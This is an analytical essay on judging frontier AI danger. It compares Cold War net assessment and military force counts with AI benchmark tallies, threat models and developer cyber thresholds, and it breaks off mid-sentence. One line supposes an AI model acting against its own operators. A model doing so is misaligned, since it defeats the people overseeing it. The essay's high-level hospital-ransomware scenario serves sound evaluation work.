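# Net assessment and benchmark tallies as ways of judging frontier AI capability

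## What benchmark tallies and net assessment are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, buyers and regulators use to compare AI models. Most public statements about a model's capability rest on a tally, a judgement based on adding up or averaging scores or completed tasks. In net assessment, a method from defence planning, an analyst compares two sides by judging how they would fare against each other, given how each actually behaves. American analysts developed it during the Cold War, partly because they were unhappy with comparisons based on counts of tanks, aircraft and divisions.

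Benchmark tallies and net assessment both bear on whether a model is dangerous. A benchmark score describes what the model did in a test. Whether somebody could use that model to break into a hospital's network also depends on who that person is, what they could already do, and how the hospital's staff would respond.

### How testers measure a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To benchmark one, testers give it tasks one at a time, through text, files or access to a computer, and grade its work. They compare some answers with an answer key. For programming tasks, they usually run the model's code against a set of tests. A human expert or a second model grades essays and research plans against a marking guide. A model that solves 60 out of 100 tasks scores 60%.

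Models give different answers on different runs, so the tally depends on whether testers count a task as solved when the model gets it right on a single attempt or on any of several. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability 0.3 on each attempt, independently. On single attempts it averages 30%. If one success in five tries is enough, the figure is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Which number is more useful depends on the situation. The second may be more useful for judging the threat from a hacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts.

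A model on its own only produces output such as text. To act on that output, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A harness might let the model run commands, keep notes during a long job and try again after an error. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together. Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model to show the most it can do. They can write better instructions, allow more computing time, or train the model further so that it stops refusing. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation. A high score may overstate the model's ability if its training data included the questions or close variants of them.

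To rate a whole model with one number, analysts often fit a composite index to its results on many benchmarks. A common method is item response theory, a statistical technique from school testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together. Tallies are fairly cheap, other people can repeat them, and analysts who disagree about most other things can still agree that a model solved 60 tasks. Tallies repeated over the years also show trends that impressions would miss.

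A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattack or biological weapons. Developers can use the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, or whether to make the model open-weight, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Open-weight release is very hard to undo. Careful evaluators start from a threat model, a stated account of who would cause which harm, by what steps, and against what defences. They may then test the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, or measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already had. The results can go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

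Most of these tests still end in a count, such as the share of questions answered, the steps completed on the range, or the gap between two groups' average marks. Someone then has to use that count to draw a conclusion about the world outside the test, and net assessment might help with that step.

### Orders of battle and the Office of Net Assessment

A benchmark table resembles a military order of battle, a list of an armed force's units, strength and equipment. Intelligence staffs compile these lists because commanders can hardly plan without knowing how many divisions they face. Problems arise when an analyst treats the ratio between two such lists as a forecast. This kind of comparison is a static count, which compares forces by number or weighted number and ignores how they would fight. It leaves out supply, terrain, surprise and doctrine, the methods and habits by which an organisation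 uses what it has.

*Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) describes a case from the 1950s that shows what a count can leave out. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, were studying how hard the Soviet Union could strike the United States with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had serious engine trouble at the time, and few could have crossed the Arctic without a failure. A handful of people in the intelligence agencies knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from passing it on. Without that information, even a perfectly accurate count of the aircraft would have overstated Soviet strength. RAND's studies did overstate it, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect a gap.

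Bracken, a Yale professor of management and political science who had worked with net assessors for many years, explains the origin of net assessment by how organisations work. Large institutions divide big problems among departments. In Washington, the armed forces held the American war plans, while civilian intelligence agencies held much of what the government knew about the opponent. Many people assumed that somebody was putting the pieces back together. Bracken says net assessment began as an attempt to do that in one place.

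The Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, had agreed to create it, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), by Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of the office's staff. Its job was to give the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union: how it stood, where it was heading, where the United States was ahead or behind, and where trouble or opportunity might come from. The office was tiny by Pentagon standards, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. It sent its findings straight to the department's senior leaders so that no layer of officials could block or weaken them.

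Its founding director was Andrew Marshall, who had been writing about the difficulty of measuring military power since the 1960s. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) traces his career from joining RAND in 1949 to working for Kissinger on the National Security Council in the early 1970s and taking over the new office in October 1973. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026) gives his dates as director as 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015. By either starting date, he ran the office for more than 41 years.

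Krepinevich credits the office with seeing in the 1990s, when few in Washington did, that China meant to build the means to overturn the American-led order. But he is sympathetic to the office, and outsiders can check little of its work. Many of the studies were highly classified and some went to only one or two readers, as the political scientist Eliot Cohen wrote in a passage that The New York Times (2025) quoted. There is therefore no public record of how often the office was right or wrong, and anyone who recommends net assessment as a cure for the faults of benchmarks should probably admit that its own accuracy has not been measured. In February 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he feared the office was wasting money and not performing its mission, and asked what net assessments it had produced since 2007.

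Hegseth closed the office on 13 March 2025. He ordered managers to reassign the civilian staff, send military personnel back to their services and terminate the office's contracts, according to a memo reported in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. He also gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild it in line with his own priorities. In October 2025 he restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget.

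The office's current status is unclear. The July 2026 register from the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office lists the director's post under former and disestablished positions, doesn't mention a restoration, and names no director of net assessment among current officials. The August edition (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026) lists the post under the same heading. These listings don't necessarily contradict the restoration, because the compilers say the register is not comprehensive, and the head of a downgraded office may be too junior to appear in it.

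### The practice as Bracken describes it

The director's official duty was to compare the standing, trends and prospects of American military power with those of other countries. That description gives a beginner little idea of how to do the work. Bracken, writing for officers who had to use net assessment, calls it a practice, meaning a set of skills that people get better at, much as a business manager gets better at accounting or marketing.

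He explains the word "net" by analogy with net profit. One side's strength is a poor guide to a competition until someone accounts for the other side's actions, just as revenue is a poor guide to how a firm is doing until someone subtracts the costs. (By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the opponent.) The analogy is loose, because revenue and costs are in the same currency and costs don't react to being subtracted, whereas the two sides' actions may have no common unit and Red can respond to Blue.

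Bracken describes six perspectives. The most basic is strategic interaction, which means the analyst has to think about how Red will respond to whatever Blue does. Bracken says game theory, the mathematics of such situations, has never proved all that useful here, because the moves come from sprawling organisations rather than single calculating players. Another perspective is therefore bureaucratic behaviour, on which net assessors disagreed with the Pentagon's mathematical analysts. The Soviet Union, for example, never matched its weapons efficiently to American weaknesses. Design bureaus with political clout or prestige got a disproportionate share of the money, and an analyst who assumed the resulting arsenal followed a careful master plan would get Soviet strategy wrong.

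Net assessment also looks at long time spans. Governments tend to think in news cycles and terms of office, so they can miss changes that look trivial from one year to the next. Bracken noted in 2006 that China had more than 800 missiles facing Taiwan, up from almost none twenty years earlier. Perceptions of power also lag behind reality. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther reported that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, based on what well-placed people in six countries had told him that summer. Within months the war had shown that Britain was a distant third. Net assessors do use numbers, and the missile example is itself a count repeated over time.

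They also look for neglected questions. In the 1970s, Bracken heard the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn tell a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's leading experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official asked how anyone could be an expert on that, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days the week before, which was more thought than the whole department had given it. Bracken uses the story to show that failing to make an estimate is a common problem, and a different one from making a wrong estimate.

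Asymmetry means a difference in kind between two sides' means, aims, costs or constraints. Bracken's example is General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour markets. Over the next thirty years, Toyota and Nissan took its customers. They ran production and inventory in a fundamentally different way, so anyone comparing General Motors only with similar firms would have missed them. The remaining perspective is that strategy has many sides. Technology, people and organisation have to fit together, and wanting a military second to none is too vague to count as a strategy because it doesn't specify who gets what or how they would fight.

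Net assessors usually rely on scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgement. An analyst can use these before the problem has a clear structure, whereas optimisation methods need the structure first. Net assessors seldom build large computer models. Bracken's preferred precursor to net assessment is a two-hour calculation of fighter losses during the Battle of France in 1940, which led the British government to stop reinforcing its army on the continent and bring it home. He advises keeping the model simple and doing the complicated part by thinking.

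Net assessment produces a diagnosis. Net assessors rarely recommend a particular strategy, which Bracken regards as the policymaker's job, but they describe features that any good strategy should have.

### What the analogy needs

Very little published work applies net assessment by name to the dangerous capabilities of AI models. Evaluators do use some of the same ingredients under other names. A threat model, for instance, already includes an attacker and a set of defences. But there is no established method to borrow whole, and bringing the two fields together is an analogy. For it to hold, several things would have to be true:

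- The harm has to depend on a contest between sides. In most threat models the model is a tool, and the Red side is the criminal group, state or individual who uses it. (A model that acted against its own operators would be a side in its own right.) If a capability were so strong that no defence mattered, or too weak for any attacker to bother with, a test score would settle the question by itself.
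- Scores and harm have to come apart often enough to matter. Net assessors judge capability in a contingency, a specified situation with a place, an opponent, aims and starting conditions. If the model with the higher score were also the more dangerous one in every plausible contingency, the additional work would buy very little. This is an empirical question, and counting could win it.
- The assessor has to be able to learn how both sides behave. Marshall's office began with one enormous opponent that American intelligence had watched for decades. AI evaluators can examine the model closely, but often have only a rough idea of who would misuse it. This looks like the weakest point of the analogy, and the story of the Soviet bombers suggests that it was a weak point for the original too.
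- The assessment has to stay useful for longer than it takes to produce. The Pentagon office looked 20 to 30 years ahead, as Breaking Defense noted, while AI developers replace their models within months. A study of a single model may be stale on arrival. A study of how quickly attackers take up new models, or how quickly defenders repair their systems, could last longer.
- Somebody has to be able to act on a diagnosis. A developer with a rule that certain safeguards apply above a certain level of capability needs a yes or a no. A secretary of defense could read a subtle account of a rivalry and think it over for a year.

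## How military force counts misled, and what they got right

Net assessment is worth borrowing only if it fixes a real fault in counting, so it matters how badly military counts performed. Most of the evidence comes from Cold War comparisons of the armies of NATO, the Western alliance, with those of the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led rival. Historians' databases of earlier battles provide a second check.

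### From raw totals to weighted scores

The simplest method was to add up units and weapons. *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, began with the Defense Department's totals. The Warsaw Pact had 230 divisions to NATO's 121, and 52,000 main battle tanks to 24,250, so it looked about twice as strong. But an American heavy division had over 16,000 soldiers and a Soviet tank division about 10,500, and some of the divisions counted were airborne units with no tanks. The totals also left out France, which could have contributed up to 15 divisions.

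Lussier then compared active ground troops, adding France and Spain to NATO's side and including only those Pact troops who would go to the central front. This time NATO was slightly ahead, with 2,385,000 soldiers to 2,292,000. This comparison was also skewed, in NATO's favor, because Spain couldn't have sent combat units early in a war.

In 1972 a senior US Army planner asked the Army's Concepts Analysis Agency for a better measure than totals. The agency produced WEI/WUV (weapon effectiveness indices/weighted unit values), which went through three versions, the last in November 1979. The method sorted weapons into nine categories and scored each weapon against a reference weapon of the same kind. The M60A1 tank scored 1.00, the upgraded M60A3 scored 1.11 and the newer M1 scored 1.31.

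Each score came from a formula. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) gives the one for an armoured personnel carrier as 0.3F + 0.3M + 0.15S + 0.25T, where the letters stand for firepower, mobility, survivability and the number of troops carried. Firepower, mobility and survivability each had their own formula, and the first version of the mobility formula had eleven terms. Watts served twice in Marshall's office, so he is not neutral about static scores, but he explains in detail how they were constructed.

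The analysts then multiplied the number of weapons by the score and by a weight for the category. A tank's weight was 94, a personnel carrier's 30 and a rifle's just under 4. Panels of military experts had agreed these weights through a structured process of consensus-building. Lussier works through a division with 150 M60A3 and 150 M1 tanks:

(150 × 1.11 + 150 × 1.31) × 94 = 34,122

The division's other weapons brought its total to 122,305. A standard US armoured division scored 130,458, so this division counted as 0.94 "armored division equivalents".

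WEI/WUV improved on counting divisions, but by adding up weapon scores, it treated unlike weapons as interchangeable. One M1 tank was worth about 123 points, and four M113 personnel carriers were worth 120. A division could therefore swap a tank for four carriers and keep almost the same score, regardless of the enemy it faced. Averaging benchmark scores similarly lets a gain in programming, for example, offset a loss in chemistry.

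E. B. Vandiver, the director of the agency that had developed the scores, made a more basic complaint in a 1992 letter to Marshall, which Watts quotes. He wrote that nobody had defined what the current American scores meant, so users could read anything they liked into them. Soviet analysts had at least stated their scores as exchange rates, which a critic could dispute. They rated a tank as worth 4 to 5 artillery pieces and a helicopter as worth 6 to 9.

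### How assumptions moved the balance

Lussier applied the scores to a war in central Europe under three sets of assumptions about who would fight and how soon they would be ready.

| | Favourable to NATO | Middle | Less favourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO begins to mobilise | At once | 4 days after the Pact | 7 days after the Pact |
| France mobilises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia mobilise | No | Yes | Yes |
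| Least prepared Soviet divisions are ready | Within 90 days | Within 60 days | Within 25 days |
| Ratio of Pact to NATO strength | Never above 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 after the first 15 days | Above 3.7 on day 2, and always above 1.7 |

The weapon scores are the same in all three columns. The ratios differ because of different guesses about politics and readiness, such as whether France would join in and how quickly Western governments would react to a warning. More precise scores for tanks would not have narrowed the range of ratios. Lussier wrote that the ratios could not predict who would win, and used them only to find the conditions under which NATO might be at risk.

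Many analysts used the 3:1 rule to decide which ratios were dangerous. It holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through in a local area. Lussier reports that, across a whole theatre, most experts put the highest ratio NATO could withstand between 1.2 and 2.0.

The theatre figure is so much lower because an attacker can concentrate its forces in a few sectors. NATO divided its central region into eight corps sectors. If each corps had a strength of 1 and the Pact had a total strength of 12, the theatre ratio would be 1.5. The Pact could match NATO one for one in six sectors and send its remaining strength of 6 against the other two, which would give it 3:1 in both. NATO would move reserves to meet the attack, so the result would depend on how soon its commanders noticed. Lussier found that ratios in some northern areas could exceed 3 even under the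 middle assumptions, because several of the armies there had fewer weapons and some of those weapons were less capable.

The scores were more useful for comparing ways to spend money. Buying the latest weapons for American units would have cost up to $48 billion by 2008 and improved the theatre ratio by about 2%. Adding a division would have cost $41 billion and achieved about the same. Barriers along the border between the two Germanies would have cost no more than $5 billion and might have cut the ratio by 20% ten days after the Pact mobilised. The barrier estimate is the least reliable, because weapon scores don't account for barriers and the benefit was largest in the first few days. But an error in the weight given to tanks affects the estimates for new weapons and a new division in much the same way, so the comparison between those two can still be right even when the error is large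 enough to make a forecast wrong.

### Lanchester's square law

A static score leaves out how two forces wear each other down. In 1914 Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed a simple model of that process. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting, and let β and ρ be the rates at which one Blue unit and one Red unit destroy their opponents. Then

dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

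Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives a quantity, βB² − ρR², that stays constant during the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when it is zero. Fighting strength therefore rises with the square of numbers, but only in direct proportion to quality. If 1,000 units face 1,500, each of the 1,000 has to be (1,500/1,000)² = 2.25 times as effective as each opposing unit to make the fight even.

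A larger force benefits twice from its size because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Watts gives an example of 1,000 soldiers fighting 500, in which each soldier on either side puts 0.05 opponents out of action per time step. By the eleventh step the smaller force has no soldiers left and the larger one still has 855, enough to destroy a second force of 500.

With swords or axes, however, about the same number of men from each side can fight at any moment, no matter how many are waiting behind them. Troops of equal skill then suffer about equal losses, and a force's strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. Under this "linear law", each of the 1,000 would need to be only 1.5 times as effective as each of the 1,500 for the two forces to be equal. An analyst who knows the size and quality of both forces still has to know how they will fight before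 saying whether size or quality matters more.

The square law assumes that everyone is within range and engaged from the start, that fire falls evenly on all targets, that each side's effectiveness stays constant, and that no reinforcements arrive. The operations researcher J. H. Engel found in 1954 that a model of this kind fitted the battle of Iwo Jima reasonably well. Watts reports that most later studies found such models described large battles poorly when the fighting was not continuous.

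### Numbers in real battles

In 1987 Robert McQuie, another operations researcher, tested the idea that losses decide battles by examining 80 defeats from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half of the failed attacks ended before the attackers had lost 4% of their troops, and half of the failed defences ended before the defenders had lost 8%. McQuie attributed 64% of the defeats to enemy manoeuvre, such as encirclement or surprise, and only 12% to enemy firepower.

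Watts takes this as strong evidence against models driven by attrition. I agree, although manoeuvre and losses are harder to separate as causes than the percentages imply. Encircled troops usually give up because they expect to be killed or captured if they stay, so manoeuvre works partly through the threat of losses. Even so, Lanchester's equations don't predict who will encircle whom.

In 1993 McQuie examined force ratios in 571 battles from a database covering 1600 onward. Defenders held in only 17% of the battles in which attackers outnumbered them by at least 4.6 to 1, and in 36% when the attackers' advantage was about 3.5 or 4 to 1. When defenders had the larger force, by between 1.33 and 4 to 1, they still held in only 45%. This fits the 3:1 rule poorly, since attackers won more than half of these battles despite being outnumbered.

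Watts concludes that force ratios are not reliable predictors, which seems right. But these figures can't show how much numbers matter, because commanders choose when to attack. An outnumbered general usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops. A defender facing hopeless odds may withdraw before any battle is recorded. Both choices make the relationship between numbers and victory look weaker in the data, so a general who relied on the 45% figure to attack at bad odds would probably do worse than that figure suggests.

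An air combat exercise in Nevada in 1977 avoided part of this problem because the organisers set the number of aircraft on each side, from one against one to four against four. S. R. Dvorchak, one of its main analysts, found that in the short term numbers accounted for only about 10 to 20% of the variation in results. The rest came from what people did. Numbers mattered in the long run, he found, because pilots blundered about as often as they did something brilliant, and the effects cancelled out. A planner who cares about the average over a long campaign should therefore give numbers more weight than a pilot going into one fight should.

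Watts prefers to explain air combat outcomes by situation awareness, a pilot's grasp of where everyone is and what they are about to do. In 112 air engagements late in the Vietnam War, 81% of the losing crews did not know they were under attack or found out too late to defend themselves properly. That is a far stronger pattern than anything McQuie found for force ratios. Part of it may come from hindsight, because a crew that has just been shot down has plainly missed something. An analyst can calculate a force ratio before a war, but Watts concedes that the size of one side's advantage in awareness is often hard to estimate in advance.

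Force counts do better at predicting the outcomes of whole wars. *What Is Power* (The American Interest, 2009) reports Ivan Arreguín-Toft's finding that, in 196 wars over two centuries, the side with more military strength and population won 71% of the time. Counts could therefore predict the winner well above chance, without any knowledge of either side's plans. But when the weaker side used an asymmetric strategy, usually guerrilla warfare against a conventional army, it won almost 64% of the time. An analyst who knew the strategies in advance would have favoured the weaker side in those wars. Weaker sides presumably choose guerrilla warfare more often where the terrain and population favour it, so some of that 64% may be due to the setting.

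### The quarrel over NATO's chances

During the 1980s American scholars argued about the European balance in the journal *International Security*. The optimists, who thought NATO had a good chance of holding, did a lot of counting. John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in central Europe, partly because the Pact's overall advantage was too small to give it the local superiority it needed. Barry Posen modelled attrition and breakthroughs, and raised NATO's score to allow for its heavier spending on support. Joshua Epstein built a model that simulated losses of troops and territory as the war went on.

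Eliot Cohen attacked the optimists in 1988 and called for better net assessment. He thought they had paid too little attention to surprise, to Soviet doctrine and to the politics of an alliance whose members had to agree before they could act. Net assessors look for such factors, which in this case supported a gloomier conclusion than the models did.

The optimists also disagreed with each other. Epstein rejected the 3:1 rule, pointing to attackers who had won with much lower ratios. Mearsheimer defended it as a rule of thumb for forces of similar quality at the point where the attacker tries to break through. That claim is more sensible but harder to test, because the ratio for a whole battle may be a poor guide to the ratio at the breakthrough point.

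Lussier used Epstein's model alongside the static scores. The model included aircraft, which WEI/WUV did not, though neither method could account for morale, leadership or training. *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988), by Congress's auditors at GAO, collected expert views that were also fairly reassuring. Participants generally believed that the Pact might not have a large manpower advantage if it attacked after only a short or medium period of preparation, because it had too few troops stationed near the front.

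Tank totals had made NATO look weak, and much of the correction came from more careful counting. Nobody can say whether the optimists or Cohen were right, because the war never happened. We can learn little from the Soviet Union's later collapse about how its tank divisions would have done in Germany in 1985.

Marshall was less hostile to numbers than the reputation of net assessment might suggest. In 1986 his office and the CIA began testing several scoring systems on 20 years of data about both alliances. Before they had finished, he wrote that such measures helped in understanding long-term trends but clearly failed to predict the outcomes of military operations. His office had already used such measures to track a trend in a 1978 assessment. According to Watts, it found that the ratio of Pact to NATO ground forces in central Europe had risen from 1.5 in 1965 to 1.85 in 1977. But the ratio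 left out air power, in which both sides had come to believe that NATO had a substantial edge.

### Gross and net indicators of power

Scholars have had a similar argument about countries' economic size. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that the usual indicators exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what a country produces but doesn't deduct what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Beckley roughly measures what is left over by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

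The choice of measure can change which country comes out ahead. In Watts's figures for 2015, which adjust for the lower cost of living in China, China's GDP was $19.4 trillion and that of the United States was $17.9 trillion, so China was about 8% ahead on gross GDP. GDP per person was $14,238 in China and $55,837 in the United States. Multiplying GDP by GDP per person puts the United States ahead by a factor of about 3.6.

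Beckley reports that net indicators predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross ones. He also put the net measure into studies from leading journals, and it improved the in-sample fit in most of them. This second result is weaker evidence about forecasting, because a statistical model can match the data used to build it more closely without predicting new cases better. Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, called Beckley's article an important contribution to how scholars measure power.

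Beckley's "net" isn't quite the same as Marshall's. Beckley subtracts a country's own burdens, whereas a net assessor asks what the opponent will do. His indicator is still a tally, the product of two published statistics, which an analyst can calculate without studying any particular war. It is evidence that some of the errors people blame on counting come from counting the wrong thing. Analysts still need to ask how a country would use its resources. Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* makes this point about measures of volume generally, citing geography and network effects as factors that can decide whether a larger quantity is an advantage.

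### Bad counts and bad judgement

The RAND analysts who overestimated the Soviet bomber force could not have known about the engines. A wise strategist without that information would probably have made the same mistake, so it is a poor argument for judgement over counting. A count of the bombers able to reach the United States would have been useful to them.

Israeli tank repair in the 1973 war is a better example of what a static count leaves out. Israeli crews recovered many damaged tanks and returned them to the fighting, often quickly, while their opponents did this much less. Suppose two armies each start with 300 tanks and lose 20% of their working tanks every day, but one army repairs half of each day's losses overnight. After five days, that army has 177 tanks and the other has 98. By Lanchester's square law, the army that repairs its tanks is now more than three times as strong,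 although the two had identical counts on the first morning. Repair rates can be counted too, if an analyst thinks to include them and can find out what they are.

In France in 1940, the Allies had more tanks than Germany and roughly comparable numbers of troops, although the Germans were stronger in the air. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, argues that the critical failure was the Allied plan, which prepared for only one possible German course of action. The Allies sent their best mobile forces into Belgium while the main German armoured attack came through the Ardennes to the south. The count correctly showed that the Allies had the means to resist, but a better way of scoring tanks would not have revealed that the generals would use those forces badly. In the same campaign, a simple British count of fighter losses, which Bracken admires, led to a good decision.

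The forecasts before the 1991 war with Iraq went wrong in a different way. Most analysts correctly expected the American-led coalition to win, but published forecasts of American deaths, some of them from combat models, commonly ran from several hundred to several thousand. About 150 Americans were killed in battle. Lanchester's equations show how a forecaster can pick the right winner and still be far off on losses. If two forces of equal size meet and one is twice as effective, the winner loses 29% of its strength. If it is 20 times as effective, it loses 2.5%. The forecaster has to estimate that effectiveness, and many overestimated Iraq's large and experienced army. The political scientist Stephen Biddle later argued that the result depended on how each side used its forces as well as on its technology.

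Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days. Russian troops failed to take it and had withdrawn from the area by early April. Russia's armed forces were several times larger than Ukraine's, and its defence budget was larger by an even wider margin, but the failure is less surprising if we count only the troops available at the start. Russia had assembled somewhat under 200,000 for the invasion, and Ukraine had about that many on active service before it called up its reserves, so across the whole country Russia was far short of a 3:1 advantage.

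An official who had counted only the troops available for the invasion would have had good reason to doubt that Russia could conquer Ukraine quickly. That count would still have been an incomplete guide, because Russia had a large local advantage north of Kyiv and failed there anyway. The bigger mistakes were about how well Russian units would work together and how hard Ukrainians would fight. Those were errors of judgement, like those of Team B, a panel of outside experts who overestimated Soviet strategic forces in 1976.

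## Stating the question: capability to do what, for whom and against whom

In Lussier's study of the European balance, assumptions about who would fight and how soon mattered more than the weapon scores. An assessor therefore has to decide which contest to assess before counting anything. Andrew Marshall gave the reasons for this seven years before he took over the Office of Net Assessment.

### Marshall's argument

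In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that a country's military power can only be estimated relative to another country or alliance. He thought it unclear what people meant when they said, as they often did, that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, because other countries' forces had grown too. A useful estimate would describe how well one country's forces could deal with another's in a range of contingencies.

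Most estimates at the time were tables of soldiers and weapons. Marshall called such tables an "evasion" of the problem because they leave out what the forces could do to each other. They also omit distance, bases and supply, which can decide a war. To draw a conclusion from a table, readers must add their own assumptions about how the fighting would go, and the easiest assumption is that equal forces have equal power. Marshall cited Germany's victory in 1940 as evidence against it. He still found the Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly tables very useful, and thought such figures could be inputs to an estimate.

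He described one attempt that went further, in which analysts drew lines across Asia to show how far the transport network would let the United States or China support a given number of units. The two countries' lines met rather far inside the continent, even in difficult areas such as India's northern borders, which contradicted a common view. The analysts were still counting forces, but they counted those that could operate in a particular place.

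Marshall wanted a proper estimate to include a description of both sides' forces and a method for working out what would happen in specified contingencies, each defined by the location, how the war started and the technology available. The method was the hard part because existing calculations tended to assume that both sides would use their forces equally well, whereas real wars are full of human error, misguided doctrine and stodgy planning.

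Forecasting the opponent's forces was also hard. Marshall doubted that anyone could do it well more than about four or five years ahead without understanding how military bureaucracies make decisions. In a planning game at RAND, players designed forces for both sides under realistic budget limits. They got rid of ineffective weapons unusually fast and ended up with much tidier forces than any real government had.

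### When "more powerful" does not produce a ranking

Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive. Height is transitive: if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Ann must be taller than Carol. Marshall gave no example of how power might differ, but it is easy to make one up. Suppose three countries could fight each other in three contingencies, with these winners:

| Contingency | A against B | B against C | C against A |
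|---|---|---|---|
| Naval blockade | A | B | A |
| Mountain war | B | B | C |
| Tank battle on a plain | A | C | C |
| **Winner of two out of three** | **A** | **B** | **C** |

Country A is stronger than B, B is stronger than C, and C is stronger than A, so no country is the most powerful, even though each comparison in the table is clear.

One way to try to break the cycle is to give the contingencies weights that add up to 1, and call one country stronger than another if it wins contingencies with more than half the total weight. The cycle remains if every weight is below a half. If the blockade gets a weight of 0.6, the ranking becomes A, B, C, which is the ranking for a blockade alone. Marshall suggested basing the weights on subjective views of how likely each contingency was and how much it mattered to do well in it, so a ranking made this way partly reflects the planner's priorities.

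The weights given to different contingencies don't matter if one side does at least as well as the other in all of them. Marshall noted that planners could often design a new programme that was better in every contingency, but that one side's existing forces were unlikely to be better than the other's in every one.

Cycles also occur in AI benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models' accuracy, speed and brevity on exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. When they searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures, they found cycles in 51 of the subjects. Averaging each model's ranks always avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude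 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's own results had changed.

These cycles are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the researchers were looking for cycles and because brevity has little to do with danger. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles between whole models were rare when GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers of 20 models against each other. Intransitivity was most pronounced among models of similar ability, so a tally can probably identify the stronger of two models when the gap is large. But neither experiment had an opponent, and an attack that works against one defence may fail against another.

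### Threat models as contingencies

Marshall's complaint about comparing 1966 with 1960 also applies to the claim that this year's AI model is more dangerous than last year's. The new model may be better at finding software flaws, but defenders may be using it to find and repair the same flaws. An evaluator can use a threat model to account for the opponent.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how to build a threat model in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers usually start from a severe outcome, drawing on past attacks and expert advice. They specify the attacker's skills and resources, the weakness the attacker would exploit, and the steps from planning to harm. Then they identify the steps that most attackers currently can't manage and ask whether the AI model would help with those.

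A criminal group might enter a hospital's network with a stolen password, gain control of more computers, copy the patient records, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Like a military contingency, this scenario has a place, an opponent, an aim and starting conditions. It can also include the AI developer's own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* judges the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that take the company's safeguards into account.

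Developers have chosen different contingencies, however. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026:

- Amazon asked whether a model could help a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- One of Meta's thresholds was the automated takeover of a company-sized network that followed best security practice.
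- Google DeepMind's referred to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", without naming an attacker or a target.

Two companies could therefore ask quite different questions and both truthfully say that a model was below their cyber threshold. Most of the thresholds also left out highly skilled attackers such as state hacking groups, though Microsoft's top level covered help for well-resourced experts. The forum noted that AI might have less immediate effect on highly skilled attackers, but they could do the most harm.

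### Which question each assessment answers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common types of assessment. They can all use benchmarks, but they answer different questions.

In a relative capability assessment, evaluators check whether a new model is more capable than one they have already examined. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they judged safe to release, they may infer that it is safe as well. This resembles Marshall's case of a programme that is better across the board, because no one has to decide how much each test matters. The assessment is also quick, usually taking days. But it relies on the earlier judgement still being right, and attackers may have found better ways to use models since then. The inference is also weaker when the new model has a kind of ability that the old tests don't measure, such as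 operating a computer.

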